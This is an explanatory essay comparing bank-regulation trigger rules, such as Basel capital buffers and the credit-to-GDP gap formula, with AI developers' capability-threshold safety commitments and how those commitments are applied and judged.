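# Indicator-triggered AI safeguards and the record of financial regulation

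## What a trigger rule is, and why regulators write one in advance

A trigger rule is an advance commitment to take a stated action when a stated measurement crosses a stated threshold. Bank regulators have relied on such rules for decades. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began publishing their own in 2023, and some governments have since based laws on them.

One trigger rule comes from the Basel Committee, an international committee of central banks and supervisors whose standards national authorities put into law. Under its *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, a bank whose main capital ratio is between 5.125 and 5.75 percent may pay out at most 20 percent of its earnings in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. At or below 5.125 percent it may pay out nothing, and above 7 percent the restriction does not apply.

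The AI counterpart is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold must also have effective safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model, Astra, had reached Critical for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

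The two commitments have the same form. An accountant can check the bank's ratio, but OpenAI's threshold is described in words, so somebody has to judge whether a model fits it.

### Bank capital in brief

A bank's capital is the funding that takes losses before depositors do. Suppose a bank holds $150 million of loans and bonds and owes $142 million to depositors and other ordinary lenders. The remaining $8 million is capital. If borrowers default on $5 million, capital shrinks to $3 million and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers default on $10 million, the bank cannot repay everyone.

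Some assets are more likely to lose value than others, so regulators usually weight them by risk before computing the ratio. Say the bank holds $40 million of government bonds weighted at zero, $60 million of home loans at 50 percent, and $50 million of business loans at 100 percent. With these illustrative weights, its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 30 + 50, or $80 million. Suppose $4.4 million of its capital is Common Equity Tier 1, the strictest kind, which consists mostly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Its main ratio is then 4.4 divided by 80, or 5.5 percent. At that ratio, if the bank earns $1 million this year, it may pay out no more than $200,000.

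The Basel Committee sets the minimum at 4.5 percent for this strictest kind of capital and 8 percent for all capital together. The payout limits apply to the 2.5 percentage points above 4.5 percent, so they stop at 7 percent. A bank in that range can still lend and take deposits as usual.

All of this is microprudential regulation, which aims to keep individual firms sound. Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the whole financial system stable. It is needed because banks that each look prudent can still deepen a recession if they all cut lending at once to protect their capital ratios. The main macroprudential trigger is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must hold when credit has grown too fast and may use once regulators release it in a downturn.

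Like macroprudential rules, AI safeguards are meant mostly to prevent harm to people outside the firm. But the macroprudential record is short. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer surveyed 33 countries in *The countercyclical capital buffer* (2020) and found that only 15 had announced a buffer above zero by the end of 2019. The Covid-19 downturn of 2020 was the first in which many countries released one, so the record includes only one worldwide episode.

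Some of the best evidence on triggers therefore comes from microprudential rules and from market rules, such as the trading halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall by a set percentage. Prompt corrective action, a 1991 US rule that requires increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls, provides the most evidence. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, published *Bank Regulation* (2011), more than 300 insured institutions had failed since 2007, and GAO analysts could check whether the trigger had come in time for each one. These rules serve different purposes from AI safeguards, and a bank supervisor applies a trigger to another firm while an AI developer mostly applies it to itself, so findings about slow indicators should carry over to AI better than findings about enforcement.

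### The parts of a trigger rule

Every trigger rule has six parts:

1. an indicator, the quantity to watch;
2. a threshold, the level at which something must happen;
3. a required action;
4. a person or body who decides whether the indicator has crossed the threshold;
5. a way to relax the requirement;
6. a way to amend the rule itself.

A rule can be sound in five of these and still fail on the sixth.

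An indicator is useful only if it moves early enough. The capital ratio is a lagging indicator. GAO noted that problems with a bank's loans, earnings or management typically appear before its capital falls. The usual indicator for AI is a model's performance on tests of dangerous abilities.

Bank thresholds are numbers, while AI thresholds are mostly described in words. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one threshold at systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

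The required action can come in steps or all at once. Under the Basel rule, the share of earnings that a bank must keep rises from 40 percent to 60, 80 and 100 as its capital ratio falls, so crossing any one threshold is not disastrous for the bank. Holding back a finished AI model is a much larger step, so its developer is more tempted to dispute whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Trigger rules differ in who decides. Among the 33 countries in the survey, the central bank's board sets the countercyclical buffer in 20, and the government sets it in Denmark, Norway and Poland. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, so the firm that wants to sell the model also makes the decision.

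A requirement need not be relaxed in the same way it was imposed. A country that raises its countercyclical buffer gives banks up to 12 months' notice, while a cut takes effect immediately. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer found that most national frameworks cover the buffer's release, and the circumstances that would justify it, only briefly. Officials who want relief that the rule does not provide must amend the rule or override it, meaning suspend, weaken or ignore it when it binds or is about to bind.

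Financial rules and AI policies differ most visibly in how quickly they are amended. The Basel Committee published technical amendments to its text on capital buffers in November 2023, and the version that includes them takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Quick revision is useful while people are still learning what to measure, but it also lets a developer rewrite a threshold shortly before one of its own models reaches it.

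### Why commit in advance

A regulator has no obvious reason to bind itself to a rule in advance. A competent official who sees the facts as they arrive ought to do at least as well as one following instructions written years earlier. This objection weighed heavily against rules until 1977. As *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts, it seemed that any desirable policy could just as well be adopted by discretion.

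In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government that decides case by case can make the best decision available each time and still end up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. They give the example of a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build the houses, and the army engineers then build the levees.

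Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out. A bank regulator faces the same problem. The following figures are invented, but the reasoning applies generally.

Suppose closing a weak bank now would cost $10 million in payouts to depositors and disruption to borrowers. If the regulator waits, the bank has a 60 percent chance of recovering at no cost and a 40 percent chance of collapsing later at a cost of $20 million. The expected cost of waiting is $8 million, so a regulator who considers only this bank will wait.

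A year earlier, the bank's owners were deciding how much risk to take. If they were sure the regulator would close a weak bank, they would lend carefully, and their bank would have a 10 percent chance of becoming weak. That chance would be 30 percent if they expected the regulator to wait, because they would gamble, knowing they would keep the gains and stay in control after losses.

| What the regulator does | Chance of weakness | Cost if weak | Expected cost |
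|---|---|---|---|
| Closes every weak bank under a binding rule | 10% | $10 million | $1.0 million |
| Decides case by case, and so waits | 30% | $8 million | $2.4 million |
| Promises closure, is believed, then waits | 10% | $8 million | $0.8 million |

The binding rule costs less than half as much as deciding case by case. Breaking the promise, shown in the bottom row, looks best of all, but only if the owners don't expect it. They can do the same arithmetic as the regulator, so an announcement that doesn't bind the regulator produces the result in the middle row.

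In Kydland and Prescott's algebra, an official who decides late leaves out one term, the effect of the expected policy on earlier behavior multiplied by the effect of that behavior on welfare. In the bank example, this is the jump from 10 to 30 percent. If the expected policy didn't affect earlier behavior, deciding late would do no harm. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains their Nobel prize, stresses that the harm arises even when a government wants exactly what its citizens want.

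Real supervisors have further reasons to wait. In *Bank Capital Forbearance and Serial Gambling*, Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2020) model a supervisor who can force weak banks to rebuild their capital, but who faces adverse political and fiscal consequences for doing so. These consequences undermine the supervisor's commitment to intervene and lead to forbearance, the choice not to enforce a rule against a weak firm in the hope that it recovers. Banks that doubt the supervisor will act have less reason to raise capital on their own.

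Writing the rule down does not solve this problem by itself. According to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, an economics primer, a commitment holds when the later official lacks either the opportunity or the incentive to break it. A law against bailing out giant banks is its example of a commitment that meets neither condition. Legislators can repeal the law, as the US Congress in effect did when it created a rescue program in 2008, and they have reason to do so in a crisis, when the alternative to a bailout may be a depression. The primer recommends making the failure of a large bank survivable, partly through high capital requirements, so that keeping the promise is no longer ruinous. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker deviates, and a slow process for changing them except in emergencies, perhaps with a two-year delay before any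 new rule takes effect.

### The case for discretion

The best argument against writing a rule in advance is that no one can foresee every situation. A rule that requires regulators to close weak banks could in principle include any number of exceptions, such as for a general panic or an earthquake, but its writers can list only the ones they think of.

How much this matters depends on how bad the surprises are. Suppose that one weak bank in ten turns up during a panic that regulators did not foresee when they wrote the rule, and that closing a bank in a panic costs $40 million while the cost of waiting stays the same. The expected cost of the binding rule rises from $1.0 million to $1.3 million, still below the $2.4 million expected cost of deciding case by case. If closing a bank in a panic sets off further failures and costs $200 million, the rule's expected cost rises to $2.9 million,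 which makes deciding case by case cheaper. An emergency exception would help, but whoever has to declare the emergency faces the same temptation to wait.

Many regulators have adopted guided discretion, in which officials use a formula to calculate a recommended action and then decide whether to take it. They set the countercyclical buffer this way, and Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer found that buffer decisions have relied more on judgment than on the formula.

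### If-then commitments for AI

In AI, a trigger rule is usually called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023 with the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute for international affairs. The basic form is "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment and, if necessary, development.

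Karnofsky's main example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model reaches the threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, if its advice would give such a person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even keep the model.

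No one can directly test whether a model would help novices build a weapon, because that would mean asking novices to build one. Developers use easier tests instead, such as biology exam questions, and can leave a safety margin by acting when a model nears the tripwire.

Karnofsky claims two main benefits for voluntary commitments. They let companies test and debug a scheme that governments might later make compulsory, and build agreement around it. They also help a developer work out which safeguards it will need and roughly by when, so that it can hire and plan for them. Neither benefit requires people to agree on whether the danger is close. Someone who thinks the capability will never arrive can sign the same commitment as someone who expects it next year, because the skeptic expects to do little more than run the tests.

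These are good reasons to prepare and to learn, but Kydland and Prescott's reason was to bind a future decision-maker who will want to do something else. Karnofsky promises little on that point. In the primer, he warns against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also accepts that early commitments may contain an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a noncompliant rival comes close to building more capable models.

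A developer with a finished model and unfinished safeguards is in much the same position as the regulator with a weak bank. The company can see what it would lose by delaying, the harm from going ahead is uncertain, and under a purely voluntary framework the company can change the rules. Outside enforcement is the obvious remedy, and Karnofsky argues that the scheme will need it in the long run. Legislators have made a start. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

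## From credit growth to required capital: the countercyclical buffer formula

Banks can raise capital most easily during a boom, when profits are high and losses are few, but that is also when they see the least need for it. The countercyclical buffer requires them to raise it then, so officials must distinguish a dangerous boom from ordinary growth. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives officials a formula that uses the amount of credit in the economy to calculate a buffer rate between 0 and 2.5 percent of banks' risk-weighted assets. Officials who choose a different rate must publicly explain why.

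### From credit to a gap

The first step is to divide credit by GDP. Credit here means the debts of households and non-financial companies, whoever lent them the money. Counting only bank loans would give banks a reason to steer lending elsewhere, and the narrower measure was a considerably worse predictor of banking stress. The Committee leaves out government debt, which tends to fall in good times and rise in bad ones. In its worked example, British credit in the first quarter of 2006 was £1,708 billion and annual GDP was £1,271 billion, a ratio of 134.3 percent.

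A high ratio is not alarming in itself, because the ratio tends to rise over decades as a financial system develops. What matters is how far it has climbed above its long-run trend. The Committee estimates the trend with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in macroeconomics. If y is the ratio in each quarter t and g is the trend, the filter picks the values of g that make this sum as small as possible:

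Σ (yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ [(gₜ₊₁ − gₜ) − (gₜ − gₜ₋₁)]²

The first part grows as the trend moves further from the data. The second part grows as the slope of the trend changes more from one quarter to the next, and λ (lambda) sets the weight on these changes. If λ is zero, the trend matches the data exactly and there is never a gap, but as λ becomes very large, the trend approaches a straight line.

Economists studying ordinary business cycles in quarterly data usually set λ at 1,600, which suits cycles of about seven and a half years. For longer cycles, they multiply 1,600 by the fourth power of the ratio of the cycle lengths. A cycle four times as long gives 4⁴ × 1,600, or 409,600, which the Committee rounds to 400,000. By using this value, the Committee assumes that credit cycles last about 30 years. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, thought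 this reasonable because crises in their data came every 20 to 25 years on average. All three worked at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee.

The filter is also "one-sided", so it calculates the trend for each quarter only from data up to that quarter. A fair test of the formula for 2006 must exclude credit data from 2009, because officials could not have had it. For early 2006, the British trend is 128.1 percent. Subtracting it from the ratio leaves a credit-to-GDP gap of 6.2 percentage points.

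### From the gap to a buffer rate

The last step turns the gap into a rate:

| Credit-to-GDP gap | Buffer rate, percent of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Below 2 points | 0 |
| 2 to 10 points | −0.625 + 0.3125 × gap |
| Above 10 points | 2.5 |

The coefficients are less precise than they look, because they only define a straight line from a buffer of zero at a gap of 2 to the maximum buffer at a gap of 10.

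A gap of 6, for example, gives −0.625 + 1.875, or 1.25 percent. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, all from lending at home, would need an extra €1.25 billion of capital. A bank that also lends abroad uses a weighted average of the rates in its borrowers' countries. If 60 percent of its lending were in this country and the rest in countries with a rate of zero, its rate would be 0.75 percent.

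The buffer widens the range of capital ratios in which the Basel payout limits apply. With a buffer rate of 1.25 percent, the limits begin below a capital ratio of 8.25 percent instead of 7 percent.

The Committee's figures for Britain show what buffer rates the formula would have produced around the crisis that the Committee dates to the third quarter of 2007. The rates in the last column are calculated with the formula.

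| Quarter | Ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Formula rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31 |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.50 |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.50 |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.50 |

The first signal comes three years before the crisis, which is good, but the rate doesn't reach its maximum until the third quarter of 2006. With the full 12 months' notice, the last part of the buffer would have become compulsory just as the crisis began.

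The bottom row shows a worse failure. By early 2009 the crisis was well under way, but the gap was still widening because GDP was falling while credit continued to grow. A regulator who followed the formula would have kept the whole buffer in place when banks most needed to use it. The Committee therefore tells officials to release the buffer on their own judgment, and the BIS economists found nothing that could replace that judgment. None of the economic or banking indicators they tried signalled the onset of even two-thirds of crises. Corporate bond spreads (the extra interest that companies pay over governments) signalled it in three of the four crises with data, but gave so many false alarms that they were close to useless.

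### How the BIS economists chose the indicator

Drehmann and colleagues collected data on 36 countries, in some cases back to 1960, and a list of 49 banking crises. They tested GDP growth, credit growth, money growth, share and property prices, bank profits, bank losses and several market prices as indicators. For each indicator they set a threshold, and they counted a crossing as a correct signal if a crisis followed within three years. They ignored the two years after a crisis began, since there is no point in predicting a crisis that has already started.

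Every threshold trades missed crises against false alarms. These are the results for the credit-to-GDP gap, which had usable data for 36 of the crises:

| Threshold (points) | Crises missed | False alarms, share of quarters with no crisis ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 38% |
| 4 | 17% | 29% |
| 6 | 25% | 21% |
| 8 | 31% | 16% |
| 10 | 33% | 11% |

The researchers compared indicators by dividing the false-alarm rate by the share of crises caught, and looked for the lowest ratio among thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of crises. The gap had the lowest, 16 percent, at a threshold of 10. The ratio was between 40 and 60 percent for measures of output and above 70 percent for bank profits and losses. Banks report few losses in any good year, so low losses do not distinguish a normal expansion from a reckless one. Property prices did fairly well but tended to start falling long before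 the crisis, so a buffer tied to them would have been released too early.

Crises are rare, so even the best-performing indicator would often be wrong. If a country has one crisis every 22 years, or 88 quarters, 68 quarters remain after excluding the 12 before the crisis and the 8 after it begins. At a threshold of 2, a false-alarm rate of 38 percent means about 26 quarters with an unnecessary buffer, compared with at most 12 with a justified one. At a threshold of 10, the unnecessary quarters drop to 7 or 8. This is a good argument for a sliding scale, because the alarms that are wrong most often add only a fraction of a percentage point to banks' required capital, and the full 2.5 percent applies only when the evidence is stronger.

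Some of the false alarms also had some basis. A warning four years before a crisis counted as an error, as did the warnings in Germany in the late 1990s, although German banks came under severe strain soon afterwards without a full crisis.

The Basel Committee had set the two thresholds with similar tests. It wanted the indicator to cross the lower threshold two to three years before a crisis, so that banks had time to raise capital, but to stay below it in normal times. It wanted the upper threshold to be low enough for the buffer to be full before major crises, including Japan's in the 1990s and the American one that began in 2007.

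The domestic credit gap does not measure the risks that banks take abroad. Germany's gap averaged about minus 11 points in the year before its banks got into trouble in 2007. Borrowing in Germany had not surged, but German banks had bought foreign assets that went bad.

Still, bank regulators could test a threshold against dozens of past crises and state its error rates, whereas nobody writing a threshold for catastrophic AI misuse has a comparable record.

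### Objections to the measurement

In 2011 the Spanish economists Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina objected to measuring credit relative to GDP, because the ratio rises when output falls, even if nobody borrows more. They found that in advanced countries the gap and GDP growth generally move in opposite directions, so the formula would tend to raise capital requirements in slumps and lower them in upswings. They preferred to tie the buffer to GDP growth.

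Drehmann and colleagues answered that the buffer is meant to protect banks from a build-up of risk, which is different from the business cycle. In more than half of the recessions in their data, credit was still growing in real terms. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, granted that many criticisms of the gap had merit but thought that some mistook the purpose of the buffer. They also argued that the negative correlation weakens if one leaves out periods when officials would have switched the buffer off. This is a decent defense of the gap as a warning, since GDP growth did much worse in the tests. It does not solve the problem in the British figures for 2009, where officials have to notice for themselves that the formula has stopped being useful.

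Another objection is that nobody can measure a trend well in real time, because later data change the estimate for earlier periods. Suppose the credit ratio in three successive periods is 100, 100 and 106, and λ is so large that the trend is a straight line. The best-fitting line runs through 99, 102 and 105, so the gap in the third period is 1. If the ratio then rises to 112, the best-fitting line through all four points passes through 106.6 in the third period, and the gap for that period becomes −0.6. If the ratio instead falls to 100, the gap for the third period becomes 4.2.

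Edge and Meisenzahl, economists at the Federal Reserve, measured the effect in US data for 1980 to 2010 in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (2011). They compared the gap that officials would have seen at the time with the gap calculated later from the full record, using several methods of estimating the trend. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself, and with most methods the two versions had opposite signs 25 to 40 percent of the time. Nearly all of the revision came from changes in the estimated trend rather than from corrections to the underlying statistics.

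Edge and Meisenzahl then imagined a regulator who imposes the buffer whenever the gap is in the top tenth of its history. Whatever the method, later data confirmed at most 40 percent of the alarms. Several methods gave false alarms in late 2001 and mid-2003, when the US economy was recovering from a recession. A buffer of 2 percent in late 2001, plus a further 1 percent that banks might have wanted for safety, would have left banks $58.8 billion short of capital. They cite an estimate that each missing dollar of capital reduces lending by $1.86. At that rate, the false alarm would have reduced lending by about $109 billion.

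These are large errors only if the later gap is the true one. Drehmann and colleagues ran their filter one-sided, so the miss and false-alarm rates in the table already include the difficulty of estimating a trend as it happens. An alarm can also disappear in hindsight because the boom continued, as in the example above when the ratio climbs to 112. US credit kept climbing after 2003 until the crisis of 2007, so the "false" alarms of 2001 and 2003 may have been early rather than baseless. Revisions were also smaller with a smoothing value of 400,000 than with the lower values that Edge and Meisenzahl tried.

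The econometrician James Hamilton rejects the filter altogether in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2018). Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, summarize his objections that the filter creates cycles that are not in the data, behaves inconsistently at the end of a series, and is often used with far too high a smoothing value, λ. Hamilton showed that, under simple assumptions, λ should equal the variance of the gap divided by the variance of the quarterly shocks to the trend's slope. A λ of 400,000 then implies that a typical gap is about 630 times as large as a typical change in slope. The Basel Committee based its value on an assumed cycle length and on how well the result tracked past crises, not on estimates of those variances.

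Hamilton proposed forecasting the ratio from its own older values and treating the forecast error as the gap. Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman of the BIS tested this and other proposed fixes. According to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*, they accepted that the filter has drawbacks but found problems with the replacements too. Their answer is more practical than statistical, because an indicator with a weak theoretical basis can still give better warnings than the alternatives.

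The filter may be unnecessary. Lof and Jylhä (2019), in *Mind the Basel Gap*, found that the gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over the previous 16 quarters, so a regulator could instead subtract the ratio of four years ago from today's.

The most worrying criticism is that the gap may fail to warn of the next crisis. In the Bundesbank's *On the reference indicator for determining the Basel III countercyclical capital buffer* (2019), Yves Schüler explains that the filter magnifies cycles of up to about 30 years and hides shorter ones. Credit cycles vary in length between countries and over time, and some are nearly as short as business cycles. After a very large boom, the trend also stays high for years, so credit has to grow a long way before the gap turns positive again. The US gap was still strongly negative at the start of 2018, although lending had recovered.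 Across the European countries that Döme and Sigmund studied, the median gap between 2015 and 2023 was almost 17 points below zero.

Schüler fears that such readings encourage inaction bias, the tendency of policymakers to delay a measure whose costs are visible now and whose benefits are uncertain and come later. If other indicators point to danger and the official one does not, a reluctant policymaker has a defensible reason to wait. Schüler and two co-authors built an alternative indicator that measures whether credit and asset prices are rising together. They found that it predicted crises better than the gap did, both in the G7 countries and in a group of 13 European countries.

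### Would the formula have worked before 2007?

Döme and Sigmund, who work for Liechtenstein's financial regulator and Austria's central bank, calculated how much extra capital European banks would have needed if regulators had followed the formula mechanically before the financial crisis. For each country and quarter from 2004 to 2006, they multiplied the formula's buffer rate by the risk-weighted assets of that country's banks. Data on risk-weighted assets begin only in 2007, so they estimated the earlier values from bank lending. Spanish banks, for instance, had lent €1,497 billion by the end of 2006. With risk-weighted assets estimated at 60.89 percent of that amount and a buffer rate of 2.5 percent, they would have needed €22.8 billion of extra capital.

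The paper reports that the formula would have built up a buffer of about €289 billion for Europe as a whole by the end of 2006. EU governments spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017. Döme and Sigmund conclude that the buffer would have covered this spending.

Their own breakdown by country doesn't support this. Hungary accounts for €182 billion of the total because its bank lending is listed as €11.3 trillion, more than seven times the figure for Spain. The Hungarian lending figure is almost certainly in forints, and the Czech, Danish and Swedish figures also appear to be in local currency. The seven euro-area countries on the list total only €55 billion, and converting the other four at the exchange rates of the time would add roughly €6 billion. Britain is missing from the breakdown, although the formula gave it a rate of 1.84 percent. Even with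 a generous allowance for Britain, the buffer would have covered well under half of what governments spent.

The currency problem does not affect the timing, because the gap is a ratio. The formula gave the maximum rate in every quarter from the start of 2004 in Spain, Ireland, Greece and Portugal, and from the start of 2005 in Italy. Döme and Sigmund cite this against the common view that the gap reacts too slowly before a crisis, and their argument is a good one for countries that had their own booms.

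The formula catches the 2007 crisis when applied to past data, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the Basel Committee chose the thresholds in 2010 partly to fit that crisis. Only a later credit crisis could test the formula properly.

The result also depends on which data one uses. Döme and Sigmund get a buffer rate of zero for the Netherlands throughout 2006. In the Committee's figures from 2010, the Dutch gap averaged about 10 percentage points in the year to mid-2007, enough for nearly the full buffer. The most likely reason is that the Committee had data only on bank lending for the Netherlands, while the later BIS series covers all lenders.

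A total for Europe also doesn't show whether the capital would have been in the right place. Spare capital in Spanish banks could not have absorbed losses in German ones, for which the formula gave no buffer. And because the the rate was capped at 2.5 percent, it was no higher for the worst booms than for smaller ones that reached the cap. Ireland's gap averaged 53 points in the year before its crisis, more than five times the level at which the rate stops rising, but Döme and Sigmund estimate that Irish banks would have put aside only €4.7 billion.

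Finally, Döme and Sigmund call their total an upper bound because they assume banks would have added the whole buffer to their existing capital and kept lending at the same pace. In practice, some banks would have met the requirement with capital they already held voluntarily, and more expensive credit might have slowed the boom, which would have reduced both the required buffer and the need for it. The calculation also assumes that regulators follow the formula, but the same paper finds that since 2014 European authorities have not followed it.

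## From test result to required safeguard: how AI thresholds work

The countercyclical buffer formula turns two published statistics into a buffer rate, and anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. AI developers have no equivalent formula. A developer first builds a risk model, which describes how a feared harm could come about. It then works out what an AI model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely, and sets that ability as the capability threshold. Finally, the developer tests its AI model, judges whether the results put it over the threshold, and, if they do, applies the required safeguard. Each step takes judgment, and a mistake in the risk model carries through to the later steps.

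### The steps for biological weapons

Anthropic regards the scarcity of human experts as the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons, so the risk model for biological weapons focuses mostly on the possibility that an AI model could take an expert's place. The risk model also has to cover theft, because someone who stole the model's weights could remove its restrictions.

A capability threshold must specify who gets the help and what they can then do. Anthropic has two thresholds. The lower one covers significant help with existing weapons for people with basic technical training. The higher one covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. An AI model reaches it if a well-funded team, perhaps with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic envisions perhaps hundreds of such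 specialists.

A developer also needs a baseline against which to measure how much a model helps. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. For its higher threshold, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines matter because AI models often improve in small steps. A developer that compared each model only with the one before might find a negligible difference every time, even if the steps together had made weapons much easier to build.

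Besides exam questions, developers use uplift studies, in which one group of people attempts a harmless but related task with the AI model and another group attempts it without. A poor result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to bring out the most the model can do, so tests include this effort, called elicitation. Google DeepMind tries to give its model suitable tools and enough computing power to match the systems that people will later build with it.

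Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each critical one. The alert should go off if the model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose full assessments are six months apart and scores on some test rise by 3 points a month. The alert threshold then has to be at least 18 points below the critical score. If scores start rising twice as fast, an 18-point gap gives only three months' warning, so the company has to test more often or lower the threshold.

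No one has established which test score corresponds to the critical level, so developers cannot simply calculate where to set the threshold. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety buffer, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

When the evidence is this indirect, safeguards can start at different times depending on whether the developer requires proof that the AI model is over the threshold or proof that it is not. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives an example of the stricter approach, which requires proof that the model is not over the threshold. On August 7, after a few days of tests on Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing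 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it responded by monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and evaluations. It did not announce that Astra met the threshold until September 1. If OpenAI had waited for positive evidence, the extra monitoring could have started more than three weeks later.

Acting whenever a danger cannot be ruled out is like setting a low threshold for the credit gap, because it misses fewer dangers but causes more false alarms. For AI, false alarms will probably also become more common as models improve. A low score on a biology exam is fairly good evidence that a model cannot guide a novice through laboratory work, but a perfect score does not show whether it can, because answering questions is much easier. A developer whose model scores that well needs to run harder tests or assume that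 the model can guide a novice.

The safeguards must address both misuse and theft. Anthropic screens its models' conversations with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous content, and pays outsiders to find ways around them. Google DeepMind recommends a security standard against theft that adds protection from insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It doesn't recommend a stricter standard because it thinks the people the AI model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it.

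The developer then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind requires a safety case at its critical levels, which is a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. So the developer makes two uncertain judgments, one about what the model can do and one about how well the safeguards work.

### What three developers have committed to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies that have published policies with capability thresholds. Three of the most important policies are Anthropic's (version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026), Google DeepMind's (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) and OpenAI's (version 2, April 15, 2025). OpenAI was still using its framework to classify Astra in September 2026. The table shows each policy's provisions on biological weapons.

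| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training; at a higher level, replacing a top specialist for a well-funded team | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: could open new ones | Critical: help to people with low or medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale. A lower "tracked" level covers significant harm |
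| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | An internal "governance function" |
| What follows | The company maintains or improves its current misuse filters and security | At High, security controls and, before release, safeguards against misuse | Safeguards and a review before external release, plus a safety case at the critical level |
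| When | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Before a release that might plausibly reach a threshold | Before the first external release of a new frontier model; again after a material gain in ability |

All three companies judge their own models. They differ more in what the judgment commits them to.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the higher biological threshold, it recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to get around reliably, and much stronger protection against theft. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as today's to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own,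 because if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic does promise to delay a model in two situations, but both concern models that can automate AI research. It will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to that level, or if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic does not. Crossing a biological threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to hold a model back, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the threshold or the required safeguards were in place. That was a full if-then commitment, while the current biological thresholds mostly determine what the company analyzes and which protections it maintains.

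Google DeepMind has kept a condition on release but left considerable room for interpretation. For misuse risks, the review of safeguards applies only to external deployment, so the company can keep developing the model and using it internally. A low-risk release to only a few trusted testers may skip the full assessment. If an alert goes off but the company judges the model still far from the critical level, it may move the alert. That is sensible if the alert was set too low, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether the company moved it for that reason or because doing so was convenient. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall but criticizes its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgment.

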